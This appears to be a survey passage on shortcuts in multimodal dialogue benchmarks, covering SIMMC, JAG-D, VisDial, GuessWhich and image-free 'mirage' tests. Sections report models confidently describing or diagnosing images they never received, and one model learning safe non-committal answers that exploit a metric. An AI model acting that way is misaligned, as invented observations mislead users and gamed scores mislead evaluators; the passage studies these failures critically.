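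Overall, a language model with catalogue tokens scored 67.8, against 68.6 for the LXMERT model with images. After the customer's clarification, the language model's score rose by about 4% and LXMERT's by about 5%, in relative terms. A third model, which received image features and box positions and learned to predict object attributes, improved from 66.9 to 74.3. This model differed from the others in several ways, so training on attributes may have helped as much as the image did.

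### Detecting ambiguity from the wording

SIMMC 2.0 also tests whether a model can tell when a request is ambiguous and the assistant should ask "Which one do you mean?" Whether a request is ambiguous should depend on the scene. For example, "How much is the blue shirt?" is clear if there is one blue shirt but ambiguous if there are three.

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues' 2022 model for this task reached 91.9% accuracy on a nearly even mix of clear and ambiguous requests. It received only the customer's current utterance, with no image or earlier turns. The official baseline received up to five earlier utterances and scored 73.9%.

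To find out how this was possible, Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues compared the wording of clear and ambiguous requests. Clear requests averaged 18.7 words, and ambiguous ones 13.9. Clear requests also contained more prepositions (a correlation of 0.402 with clarity) and more adjectives (0.291), as in "the two grey jeans in the back two cubbies on the right". Questions with "what" or "who" were more often ambiguous (a correlation of 0.323 with ambiguity).

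These correlations are moderate. The number of prepositions accounts for about 16% of the variation in the label (0.402² ≈ 0.16), so it can't explain an accuracy of 91.9% by itself. The researchers also didn't test whether the model used these cues. But the accuracy does show that the wording is usually enough to predict the label. This may be because a simulator planned where the assistant would ask for clarification, and people then put the planned turns into natural language. They may have worded requests vaguely when the plan called for ambiguity, regardless of what was in the scene.

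The next version of the benchmark replaced this task with a harder one, in which a model must return every object that an ambiguous request could mean instead of only detecting that the request is ambiguous. Kottur, Moon and colleagues (2023) report in *Overview of Situated and Interactive Multimodal Conversations (SIMMC) 2.1 Track* that annotators marked an average of 5.6 such objects per ambiguous request.

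The best entry in the 2023 challenge scored an F1 of 70.5 on this task, against 42.6 for the baseline. In *Which One Are You Referring To?*, Lovenia, Cahyawijaya and Fung (2023) tried three methods that use the image. One, an object detector guided by the dialogue, did no better than simple rules such as choosing every object, but the best beat the official baselines by about 20 points.

The best score in 2023 on the original task of finding the object the customer means was 94.3. According to Kottur and colleagues, the winning model combined the dialogue with the positions of the objects' bounding boxes and tokens for their attributes. A high score on SIMMC 2.1 may therefore be weak evidence that a model can recognise objects from pixels.

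### Large language models that read the metadata

In *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems*, Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle (2026) tested general-purpose language models on SIMMC 2.1 without images. The prompt lists every object with its number, a location such as "top-left", and a description such as "brown Table from the brand Modern Arts". It also includes the dialogue, with the numbers of the objects the assistant mentioned. Unlike the official challenge, this set-up gives the model each object's colour and type.

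The most successful prompt includes three worked examples and instructions to reason in steps. The model picks out the words that refer to an object, looks for objects with matching attributes, and uses the earlier dialogue to choose between matches. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 60.02 this way, compared with 51.14 with examples but no reasoning and 39.95 with instructions alone. The gain came from returning fewer wrong objects. Precision rose from 26.6% with instructions alone to 58.7%, while recall fell from 80.1% to 61.4%.

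Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle also removed parts of the prompt in the versions without reasoning. The results below are for Llama 3.3 with three examples.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 39.3 | 73.1 | 51.1 |
| No metadata | 56.9 | 45.4 | 50.5 |
| No record of which objects the assistant mentioned | 34.7 | 70.7 | 46.5 |

Removing the metadata hardly changes the model's F1, even though the only information left about the objects is their numbers and what the dialogue reveals. If the assistant recommends two rugs, with the numbers 5 and 8 attached, and the customer asks about "both rugs", the model can copy those numbers without any other information about the scene.

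With metadata, the model found many more of the right objects but also returned many more wrong ones, so the F1 scores were similar. It could use the descriptions, but not selectively enough to improve the overall score. Reasoning helped with this problem, so metadata may contribute more to the 60.02 than it appears to from the table.

Testing models on a different kind of shop shows whether they have learned more than the catalogue. Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle trained models on fashion dialogues and tested them on furniture, and vice versa:

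| Model and training data | Fashion test | Furniture test |
|---|---|---|
| BART encoder, fashion | 70.93 | 6.41 |
| BART encoder, furniture | 5.44 | 78.78 |
| Llama 3.3, fashion | 73.62 | 75.51 |
| Llama 3.3, furniture | 59.66 | 64.60 |

The BART encoder, a smaller model trained to classify each object, performed well on the kind of stock it was trained on but failed almost completely on the other kind, as one would expect if it had learned particular items or labels. The GuessWhat?! models struggled similarly with unfamiliar categories. Llama 3.3 can read "brown Table" in a description even if it has never seen that table in training. When trained on fashion, it even did better on furniture than when trained on furniture, perhaps because the fashion data has more dialogues and more crowded scenes.

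### Whether reading the metadata is a shortcut

A shop's assistant usually has a catalogue, and the software for a virtual shop also stores the position of each item. Reading colours from the catalogue is then easier and more reliable than recognising them in an image. Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle's approach is therefore sensible for such an assistant, and its transfer to furniture is good evidence that it does more than memorise stock.

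SIMMC also links each object in view to its catalogue entry, so its scores don't measure one of the hardest parts of the visual task. As with the category labels in GuessWhat?!, using the metadata is therefore a shortcut if researchers report the score as visual understanding. The same is true of catalogue tokens, even though the official rules allow them. Another drawback of these tokens is that a model must learn a new one for each new item.

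A version of SIMMC that tested vision would have to withhold the catalogue link or use items that never appear in training. Researchers could also score references like "the one on the wall" separately, since the catalogue can't be used to resolve them.

### Ambiguous instructions to a household robot

*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) introduces JAG-D, a Japanese benchmark of 480 items built from photographs taken from a robot's point of view in rooms such as kitchens and living rooms. Each item has an instruction, an earlier dialogue between a person and the robot, and a box around the target. Models tested on it get no catalogue or object numbers. AI models wrote the instructions and dialogues, and two native speakers checked and corrected them.

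The instruction is clear in 248 items and ambiguous in 232. There are four types of ambiguity:

- **Identical objects:** "pass me the mug", with more than one mug in view.
- **A shared attribute:** "pass me the white object", with several white objects in view.
- **A pronoun:** "put it on the table".
- **An omitted noun:** just "pass", which is normal in Japanese when the context makes the object clear.

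Cecchinato and colleagues tested two abilities separately. In the first test, the model receives the image and the instruction and classifies the instruction as ambiguous or unambiguous. In the second, it draws a box around the target, with or without the dialogue as input, and the box must overlap enough with the correct one. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model.

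| Instruction | Called ambiguous (%) | Correct box without dialogue (%) | Correct box with dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5.6 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Identical objects | 32.8 | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| Shared attribute | 54.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 |
| Pronoun | 96.7 | 21.3 | 63.9 |
| Omitted noun | 100.0 | 24.1 | 84.5 |

Qwen3-VL recognised every ambiguity caused by a missing noun but fewer than a third of those caused by identical objects. A missing noun can be detected from the instruction alone, as vague requests often could in SIMMC, but detecting identical objects, such as two mugs, requires the image. If all the clear instructions name their object, a program could label every instruction with a pronoun or a missing noun as ambiguous and the rest as clear. It would get 367 of the 480 items right (76%) without using the images, compared with 83% for Qwen3-VL.

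The 32.8% depends heavily on the prompt. It comes from an English prompt with examples, and without them the figure was 6.9% in English and 56.9% in Japanese. In all these versions, the model was better at recognising ambiguity caused by missing nouns than by identical objects. It may also have interpreted the task differently from the researchers, since a person asked for "the mug" might reasonably hand over either of two identical ones. High recognition rates can also be misleading. EvoVLM-JP, a Japanese model, scored 100% on every type of ambiguity because it called all 480 instructions ambiguous.

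In the second test, the dialogue helped most when the instruction lacked a noun. Accuracy rose by 60.3 points for omitted nouns and by 42.6 for pronouns, but by only 6.9 for identical objects. Part of the difference comes from accuracy without the dialogue. A random choice between two mugs in view is right half the time, which leaves less room for improvement than "pass", where the target could be anything in the room. A quarter of the ambiguous instructions also come with a dialogue that deliberately doesn't identify the target. If such dialogues are more common for identical objects, even a perfect model would improve less on those instructions.

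Two older models, GLIP and MDETR, improved from about 26% to 54% over all items. They can't process a long dialogue, so GPT-5.2 first condensed it into a short description of the target. Much of their gain therefore comes from GPT-5.2's interpretation of the dialogue.

Cecchinato and colleagues then checked what Qwen3-VL used in the dialogue. They kept the image and instruction the same and tried twelve versions of the dialogue, including the original and none at all. These are the results for ambiguous instructions:

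| Dialogue | Correct box (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.4 |
| Original, with irrelevant turns at the end | 67.2 |
| Original, with irrelevant turns in between | 66.4 |
| Robot's turns only | 66.4 |
| Turns in random order | 64.7 |
| Last two turns only | 62.9 |
| Person's turns only | 60.8 |
| Turns in reverse order | 60.8 |
| First two turns only | 48.7 |
| None | 37.9 |
| Replaced by an irrelevant dialogue | 37.9 |
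| Replaced by neutral remarks | 36.2 |

An irrelevant dialogue was no better than none, so the gain came from the original dialogue's content, not from the longer prompt. Reordering the turns reduced accuracy much less than removing or replacing the dialogue. In one benchmark dialogue, the robot asks whether the person means a black electronic device, and the person confirms. A model can use the words "black electronic device" wherever they appear in the dialogue. For clear instructions, accuracy stayed between 84% and 89% in all twelve versions.

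The experiment shows that Qwen3-VL uses the dialogue to find the object, but not how much of the image the model needs to understand. Once the dialogue has supplied the missing noun, "pass" becomes a request for, say, a notebook. If there is only one notebook in the room, recognising its category is enough. The identical objects are a better test of whether the model can combine the dialogue with the details of the scene, and its accuracy on them was only 62.1% when given the dialogue.

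## Answering VisDial without the image or the conversation

In *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue* (2018), Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues ranked the 100 candidate answers to each VisDial question without using the image, the caption or the earlier turns. Their method came close to some of the leading models on mean rank but fell far behind on the other scores. VisDial's creators disputed what the result meant.

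### Matching questions with answers

Massiceti and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique from the 1930s that finds what two sets of measurements have in common. Their method has three steps:

1. FastText, a ready-made language tool, supplies a list of 300 numbers for each word, and words with similar uses have similar lists. Averaging the lists for all the words in a question gives a single list, q. The words of an answer give a list a in the same way.
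2. CCA takes the training questions with their true answers and calculates two tables of weights, W_Q and W_A. These convert q and a into new lists that correlate as strongly as possible when the question and answer belong together.
3. For a test question, the method converts the question and all 100 candidates, then ranks the candidates by how similar their lists are to the question's.

The second step solves this problem:

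maximise corr(W_Q q, W_A a)

The method can learn that colour words go with "What color" and numbers with "How many", a language prior like those in VQA. Its two 300 × 300 tables have 180,000 parameters in total, compared with about 20 million in the neural networks of the time. Training takes two seconds, whereas one of the neural networks needed more than two days.

The table below shows results on the first release of VisDial, taken from *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) and from the reply by VisDial's creators, Das and colleagues. A lower mean rank is better, and recall is in per cent.

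| Model | Mean rank | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCIAE (question, image, history) | 14.23 | 44.35 | 65.28 | 71.55 |
| CoAtt-GAN (question, image, history) | 14.43 | 46.10 | 65.69 | 71.74 |
| Late fusion (question, image, history) | 17.07 | 41.83 | 61.78 | 67.59 |
| Late fusion (question only) | 17.89 | 39.78 | 60.58 | 66.33 |
| CCA (question only) | 16.21 | 16.85 | 44.96 | 58.10 |
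| Most common answers first | 26.50 | 23.55 | 48.52 | 53.23 |

### Close on mean rank, far behind on recall

CCA's mean rank was only two places worse than HCIAE's, but HCIAE put the true answer first more than twice as often. This is possible because mean rank depends heavily on how far down the list a model puts the true answer when it doesn't rank it first.

HCIAE ranked the true answer outside its top ten for 28% of questions, and CCA did so for 42%. The table allows a rough estimate of the average rank of those missed answers. If answers ranked 2 to 5 average 3.5 and those ranked 6 to 10 average 8, answers in the top ten contribute 1.7 to HCIAE's mean rank and 2.2 to CCA's. The missed answers must account for the rest, so their average rank was about 44 for HCIAE and 33 for CCA.

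Massiceti and colleagues suggest a reason in their 2020 paper. The neural networks learn from one correct answer per question, so training pushes that answer towards first place but does little to keep a reasonable alternative from falling to 100th. CCA learns which answers generally suit a question, which tends to keep all the suitable ones ranked fairly high.

Das and colleagues accused Massiceti and colleagues of cherry-picking mean rank. On recall@1, CCA did worse than simply ranking the most common answers first, which doesn't require reading the question. Massiceti and colleagues replied that they had named the measure in the paper, and they added it to the abstract. The mean rank comparison also covers only generative models, which learn to write answers and don't see the candidate lists in training. *Visual Reference Resolution using Attention Memory for Visual Dialog* (Seo, Lehrmann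 and colleagues, 2017) had already reported a mean rank of 4.86 on the same data with a model trained to choose among the candidates.

The result therefore doesn't show that a method without vision or dialogue matches the best models. VisDial's own baselines are better evidence of a shortcut. The late fusion model lost only 1.3 points of recall@10 when Das and colleagues trained it without the image and the history. They cite this small drop to show that the finding was not new, but it also supports the worry about the dataset. A memory network trained to choose among the candidates scored 84.49% without the image and 85.37% with it.

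Weak vision may explain part of this, as it did for counting questions in VQA. CCA can't test this explanation, because Massiceti and colleagues never gave it the test image. Even the version that used images to calculate the weights ranked the candidate answers from the question alone.

### When several candidates are right

The 2018 paper also criticizes VisDial for marking only one candidate as correct when several would be acceptable. For the question "Does she have long hair?", CCA ranked "No, it is short hair" first and the marked answer, "No", 41st, which recall@10 counts as a failure.

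Some of the paper's examples are less convincing. For "Are there people not on bus?", the marked answer was "Few" and CCA's first choice was "No people", which suits the question but contradicts the answer from the person who saw the picture. Massiceti and colleagues also split the candidates into two groups by how well they correlated with the question, and found the marked answer in the better group 87% of the time. But "yes" and "no" can both correlate well with a yes/no question, so an answer in that group can still be wrong.

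The graded scores in VisDial v1.0 provide a better test because the judges looked at the image. NDCG, the score based on their judgements, is the following sum divided by its best possible value:

Σ relevance of the answer in place i / log₂(i + 1)

Suppose the question is "Is the other dog asleep?" and the answer marked correct is "no". All four judges accept "no" and "nope", two accept "not that I can see", and none accepts any other answer. One model ranks "no" first, followed by two wrong answers. A second model ranks "nope" first, "not that I can see" second and "no" third. Only the first model gets credit under recall@1, but its NDCG is 0.53, compared with 0.97 for the second.

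CCA did poorly on NDCG, scoring 0.35 on v1.0 against 0.51 for the late fusion model with all its inputs. Massiceti and colleagues object that NDCG still tests ranking rather than answering. In 2020 they proposed having models write their own answers and comparing these with the set that the judges accepted. CCA did poorly on this test too. A version that takes its answers from similar training questions scored 0.27 on METEOR, a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.68 for HCIAE.

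NDCG also has faults. *History for Visual Dialog* reports that the judges gave the original answer a relevance of zero for 9% of the annotated validation questions and 21% of the annotated training questions. In the same paper, further training on the graded scores raised the NDCG of a model with both image and history from 60.27 to 72.22 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but lowered its recall@1 from 51.12% to 26.94%. Correcting the zero scores in the training data raised recall@1 only to 32.09%.

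The model had learned to give safe answers. In a sample of 97 questions, at least 13% of its first choices were non-committal, such as "I cannot tell". Judges may accept such answers to many questions about a photograph, so giving them became a shortcut under the new score.

### What the image and the history each add

*History for Visual Dialog* adapted the network that had won the 2019 VQA challenge and trained versions of it with different inputs. These are the results before the further training:

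| Input besides the question | NDCG | Recall@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| History, including the caption | 51.67 | 45.21 |
| Image | 59.94 | 45.95 |
| Image and history | 60.27 | 51.12 |

The model with no image scored almost as well as the one with no history on recall@1, but eight points lower on NDCG. Adding the history to the image raised recall@1 by five points and NDCG by only 0.3.

Kim, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue*, found an even larger trade-off between NDCG and recall@1. Their image-only model scored 61.04 on NDCG and 47.18% on recall@1, while their model with the full history scored 57.81 and 50.87%. They suggest that models memorise keywords from the history. When asked whether some players had spectators, one model chose an answer containing "3 persons", apparently because an earlier answer had mentioned "other 3 persons".

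Another possible reason is that earlier turns reveal how the answerer writes. Someone who has already said "nope" twice will probably say it again. Knowing this would raise recall by helping a model pick the exact answer that person gave, but it wouldn't help the model find the other acceptable answers.

### How many questions need the conversation

Pronouns such as "he" or "it" appear in 38% of VisDial questions, but these questions do not always depend on the earlier turns. If there is only one person in the picture, "What is he wearing?" is clear from the image alone.

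Kim and colleagues had two annotators check 1,000 questions about 100 images and found that 81% could be answered from the image alone. In a separate check of 200 questions, only two could be answered from the conversation alone. The history-only model in the table still ranked the true answer first for 45% of questions. People were judging whether the conversation was enough to determine the answer, whereas the model could guess from the wording of the question and the answers common in training.

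*History for Visual Dialog* showed each image and question to three crowd workers without the conversation, and kept the 885 questions on which at least two agreed. The workers could answer 67% of these confidently from the image and needed the conversation for 11%. For the rest, they mostly relied on common sense, guessed or couldn't tell. The 67% is lower than Kim and colleagues' 81% partly because these workers had more options to choose from. Kim and colleagues' annotators also saw the true answer, which makes a question look easier.

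The 97 questions in the 11% form a test called VisDialConv. After the further training, a model that uses the history to interpret the question scored an NDCG of 62.92 on it, compared with 58.65 for the image-only model. Over the whole validation set, the same two models scored 71.32 and 70.82. The history was therefore worth about four points where people said they needed it and half a point overall. (The study's recall figures for VisDialConv seem to cover all ten turns of the 97 dialogues, so they say little about these questions.)

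Four points is a small gain for questions that people couldn't answer without the history. The image-only model may have guessed well, or the model with the history may have used it poorly. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since there were only 97 questions.

*Grounded Agreement Games* (2019) points to how the conversations were set up. The questioner wants to imagine the scene, and can do so by asking a list of separate questions. Because the two people have no shared goal, they have little reason to build on earlier answers.

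### Synthetic conversations that depend on earlier turns

Seo and colleagues tested the same design on VisDial and on MNIST Dialog, a synthetic dataset they built from grids of 16 coloured handwritten digits. Questions in MNIST Dialog refer back to earlier ones, as in "What is the color of the digit at the left of it?" Adding a summary of the earlier turns raised the model's accuracy on MNIST Dialog from 90.05% to 96.39%. On VisDial, the same change lowered recall@1 from 48.53% to 48.40%.

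Even without the summary, the model still had access to some of the history on VisDial. For each earlier question, it stored which part of the image it had attended to, along with a label made from the question and its answer. The comparison therefore shows only that the summary added nothing to this memory, not that the model needed no history. Seo and colleagues also found at least one pronoun or phrase beginning with "the" in 94% of MNIST Dialog questions, but in only 52% of VisDial questions.

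In MNIST Dialog, a reference always points to the previous turn. *CLEVR-Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2019) made references harder to follow. A program with a complete record of the objects in each scene generated 4.25 million questions about computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders, and limited questions that need no history to under 20%. "What about that cylinder?" might refer to something from one turn earlier or ten, and the average distance is 3.2 turns. Every answer is a single word, so plain accuracy can replace the disputed rankings.

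| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random answer of the right type | 33.4 |
| Late fusion, question only | 40.3 |
| Late fusion, question and history | 44.1 |
| Late fusion, question and image | 50.4 |
| Late fusion, all three | 55.9 |
| NMN (no history) | 56.6 |
| CorefNMN | 68.0 |

On CLEVR-Dialog, the late fusion model scored 15.6 points lower without the image and history. On VisDial, a similar change lowered its recall@1 by about two points. The scores are on different scales, but a model clearly gains more from the image and history on CLEVR-Dialog.

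CorefNMN, the best model, looks up what an expression referred to earlier and then finds that object in the image. It was at least 30 points less accurate on questions that refer to an earlier object than on questions that need no history. The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so references may not explain the whole gap. Comparing CorefNMN with NMN, the same design without the history, better isolates the effect of history. The two models did about equally well on questions that need no history, but CorefNMN was 11.4 points better overall.

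CorefNMN was also weak on questions about the whole conversation, such as "How many other objects are present in the image?", where a simpler network that summarises all the turns beat it by 20 points. A single score for "using history" would not distinguish finding one earlier object from keeping track of all of them.

### What the caption gives away in GuessWhich

GuessWhich turns VisDial into a game. A questioner model reads the caption of a hidden image, asks ten questions about the image, and then ranks 9,628 images by how likely each is to be the hidden one. The usual score is the mean percentile rank, which is 50 for random guessing. Each point equals about 96 places in the ranking.

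Testoni, Shekhar and colleagues, in *The Devil is in the Details*, built a simple questioner that scored 89.38 from the caption alone and 95.54 after ten turns. The dialogue helped this model, moving the right image from about 1,020th place to 430th on average. But a guesser that received only the caption, and processed it with an extensively pre-trained language network, scored 96.90, so better processing of the caption raised the score more than ten turns of dialogue did.

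Testoni and colleagues conclude that the dialogues mainly teach the model language during training and do little to identify the image. Part of their evidence is that their guesser stayed at chance when trained on captions alone or dialogues alone, and learned the task only with both. The chance-level results are more likely due to a failure of training than a lack of information, because the caption alone was enough for the pre-trained version.

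Dialogue can help more when the questions are better. AQM+, a model that picks the question it estimates to be most informative, rose from 88.50 with the caption to 97.45 after ten turns. Testoni and colleagues' model gained little from the human conversations in VisDial after the third turn, but the people who wrote those conversations were not trying to pick out one image among thousands.

### Multi-turn benchmarks in 2026

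All these experiments on VisDial, CLEVR-Dialog and GuessWhich used small networks from about 2016 to 2020. JAG-D, the household benchmark from 2026, is a more recent test of whether earlier turns matter. Removing the dialogue nearly halved Qwen3-VL's accuracy on its ambiguous instructions.

In *GroupToM-Bench*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make the image matter as well. Each of their 240 scenarios combines a group conversation with a picture of the people in it. Models must work out, for example, whether everyone privately dislikes a plan they have all agreed to. A facial expression may contradict what someone says. Reviewers flagged scenes in which the picture added nothing, and annotators then changed the picture or the questions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that models can still answer some items from the text alone.

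GPT-5 scored 76.7% on questions about what individuals believe and 45.0% on predicting what the group will do, compared with about 90% for people on both. Random guessing would score 6.7%, because a model must select exactly the right combination of four options. But a model could still work out the answer from the conversation alone. Since a program generated each picture to fit a written scenario, the faces may often repeat what the dialogue already implies. Showing the same conversation with different expressions that change the correct answer would test whether a model uses the faces.

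## Large models that answer with the image removed

The blind baselines for VQA and VisDial learned to guess answers by training on questions from the same source as the test. Large vision-language models often don't need this benchmark-specific training, because their general training data may include the relevant knowledge, or even the test questions and answers.

### Where a blind answer can come from

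Some questions need only world knowledge. The answer to "Which part of the flower in the diagram produces pollen?" is "the anther" for almost any flower.

A model can answer some multiple-choice questions without the image by eliminating implausible options. Suppose a question asks what the dog is doing and offers "sleeping", "reading a newspaper", "driving a bus" and "repairing a clock". Only the first is plausible. Ruling out even two of the four options and guessing between the rest raises the expected score from 25% to 50%.

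A third source is memorization of the test data. If a question asks for the number on a bus and the answer is 73, the wording gives no clue to the answer, so a model that reliably answers correctly without the photograph has probably seen the question and answer in training. Large models can also learn patterns in a dataset, such as the answer "yes" to questions about clock towers, if their training included similar questions.

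*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) attributes blind answers to world knowledge and to wording or options that leave only one plausible answer. How to repair a benchmark depends on the source. Making the wrong options more plausible would make elimination harder but wouldn't stop a model from remembering the answer. Keeping the test private would help only with the remembering.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

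In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to questions about an image they were not given. They call a response a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. In a hallucination, by contrast, a model adds false details to something it did receive.

One study sent models 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates, without any images. GPT-5 judged the responses. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them produced mirages, answers that treat the missing image as if it were present, more than 60% of the time on average. For most, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark tests.

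The models described the missing images in detail. For the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described anatomical features that fit its answer. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas number plate and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd.

GPT-5, the judge, was instructed to check only whether a response mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty, and to count every other response as a mirage. The 60% is therefore best read as how often models failed to point out that the image was missing.

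Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical images, 200 times each. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have made the model more likely to report a disease. But software that passes images to a model could well send a similar message after a failed upload. The models detected missing images more often in ordinary chat apps, but mentioning an attachment largely removed this advantage.

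### Six benchmarks without their images

Asadi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (yes/no questions about radiology images), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). The others were MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, and two video benchmarks, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. For each model and benchmark, they calculated

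mirage-score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

The models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without the images. This average ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues report that medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

These scores measure how often a model can find the right answer from the text. They do not show whether it believed it had an image or invented one. The multiple-choice prompts required exactly one option, and the VQA-RAD prompt required a "yes" or "no", so a model that noticed the missing image could not report it without breaking the instructions.

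The prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate comparison, adding the name raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This suggests that the model had learned something about these datasets, perhaps from test questions in its training data. But it may also have used the name only to infer what kind of answer to expect.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt explained that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two. If the instruction had no effect and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

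Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model works in two modes, and that when it behaves as if it had an image, it can use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. They may be right, but the new instruction also told GPT-5.1 to rely on its knowledge and to explain its choice, and either change could have affected the score. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess. Whatever the cause of the difference, this result suggests that they will miss some.

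### What the mirage-score leaves out

Correct guesses raise the mirage-score. Random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so a model that scores 50% with images has an expected mirage-score of at least 0.5, even if the text contains no clues. On yes/no questions, random guessing scores 50%, which alone gives a model that scores 70% with images an expected mirage-score of 0.71.

The plain difference between the two accuracies avoids this ratio but has its own blind spot. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use a corrected ratio that subtracts chance from both scores:

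(accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

where c is the chance level. To see what this measures, suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)c, so s = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the s without images by the s with images gives the corrected ratio, which is therefore the share of the model's knowledge that survives without the image.

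Here are four hypothetical results on four-option questions:

| With image (%) | Without image (%) | Mirage-score | Difference (points) | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 25 | 0 |
| 35 | 25 | 0.71 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 60 | 0.67 | 30 | 0.54 |

In the first two rows the text doesn't help the model, but the mirage-scores are 0.50 and 0.71. The second and third rows have the same difference, although the model in the second row only guesses without the image, while the model in the third gets most of its above-chance score from the text.

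Ye and colleagues found this in practice with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model. BLINK, a test of visual perception, and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, seemed almost equally easy to answer without the images, with raw ratios of 0.83 and 0.85. Correcting for chance lowered the ratios to 0.27 and 0.66. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), an audit of traffic-video benchmarks, also measures blind accuracy relative to chance.

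The same correction applies to part of the *Mirage* data. While filtering three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues counted how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images. The table below combines these counts with the models' normal accuracies. The assumed chance level is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options, and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark and model | With images (%) | Without (%) | Difference | Mirage-score | Corrected ratio |
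|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
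| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Average accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.47 when the images were removed. The models kept about half of their above-chance accuracy on these three benchmarks, which is a lot for tests of visual understanding.

Asadi and colleagues also state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain on MedXpertQA-MM was also larger than its score without images. The counts may come from a different run than the main results. After subtracting chance from the accuracy without images, it is larger than the gain from images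 in only five of the nine rows.

Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images and less accurate without them on all three benchmarks. Better vision could explain the gain with images but not the drop without them, which may have happened because the newer model declined to answer more often. A model that always declined would have a mirage-score of zero, however easy the questions were to guess, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is good.

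The correction makes little difference at the top of the range. The 99% figure is probably for VQA-RAD, since the ratios for the other two medical benchmarks are much lower. If a model scored 70% on VQA-RAD's yes/no questions with images and 69.3% without, the corrected ratio would still be 0.97, and the images would add almost nothing to the score.

### When a guess does better than chance

The corrected ratio assumes that a model without information guesses evenly among the options, but a model may favour an option that happens to be right. In October 2026, researchers demonstrated this with pictures of 3D objects made of 10 to 15 blocks. They asked how many blocks each object had and offered five options, always putting the right number third. Without the pictures, Gemma4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, chose the third option every time and scored 100%.

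The researchers fixed the layout as a control. Gemma4-31B did not need the number of blocks or the rule, because its default choice matched the position of the answer. With the pictures included, the same layout raised the accuracy of twelve open-weight models by an average of 39 points compared with asking for the number directly. Anyone who saw only the multiple-choice scores might have concluded that the models could count blocks.

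Models can also get open-ended questions right without the image, even though the chance level for these questions is usually set at zero. In one task, which asked how many floors of an object were visible, three models tested without images answered "3" every time and were right in 43% of cases. A safer baseline than zero is the score of the best constant answer, such as "yes" in VQA.

### How much other benchmarks depend on the image

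Yuan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 18 benchmarks with 23,250 questions in total. They gave the models only the text of each question and collected eight responses from each model. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the university-level benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was developed.

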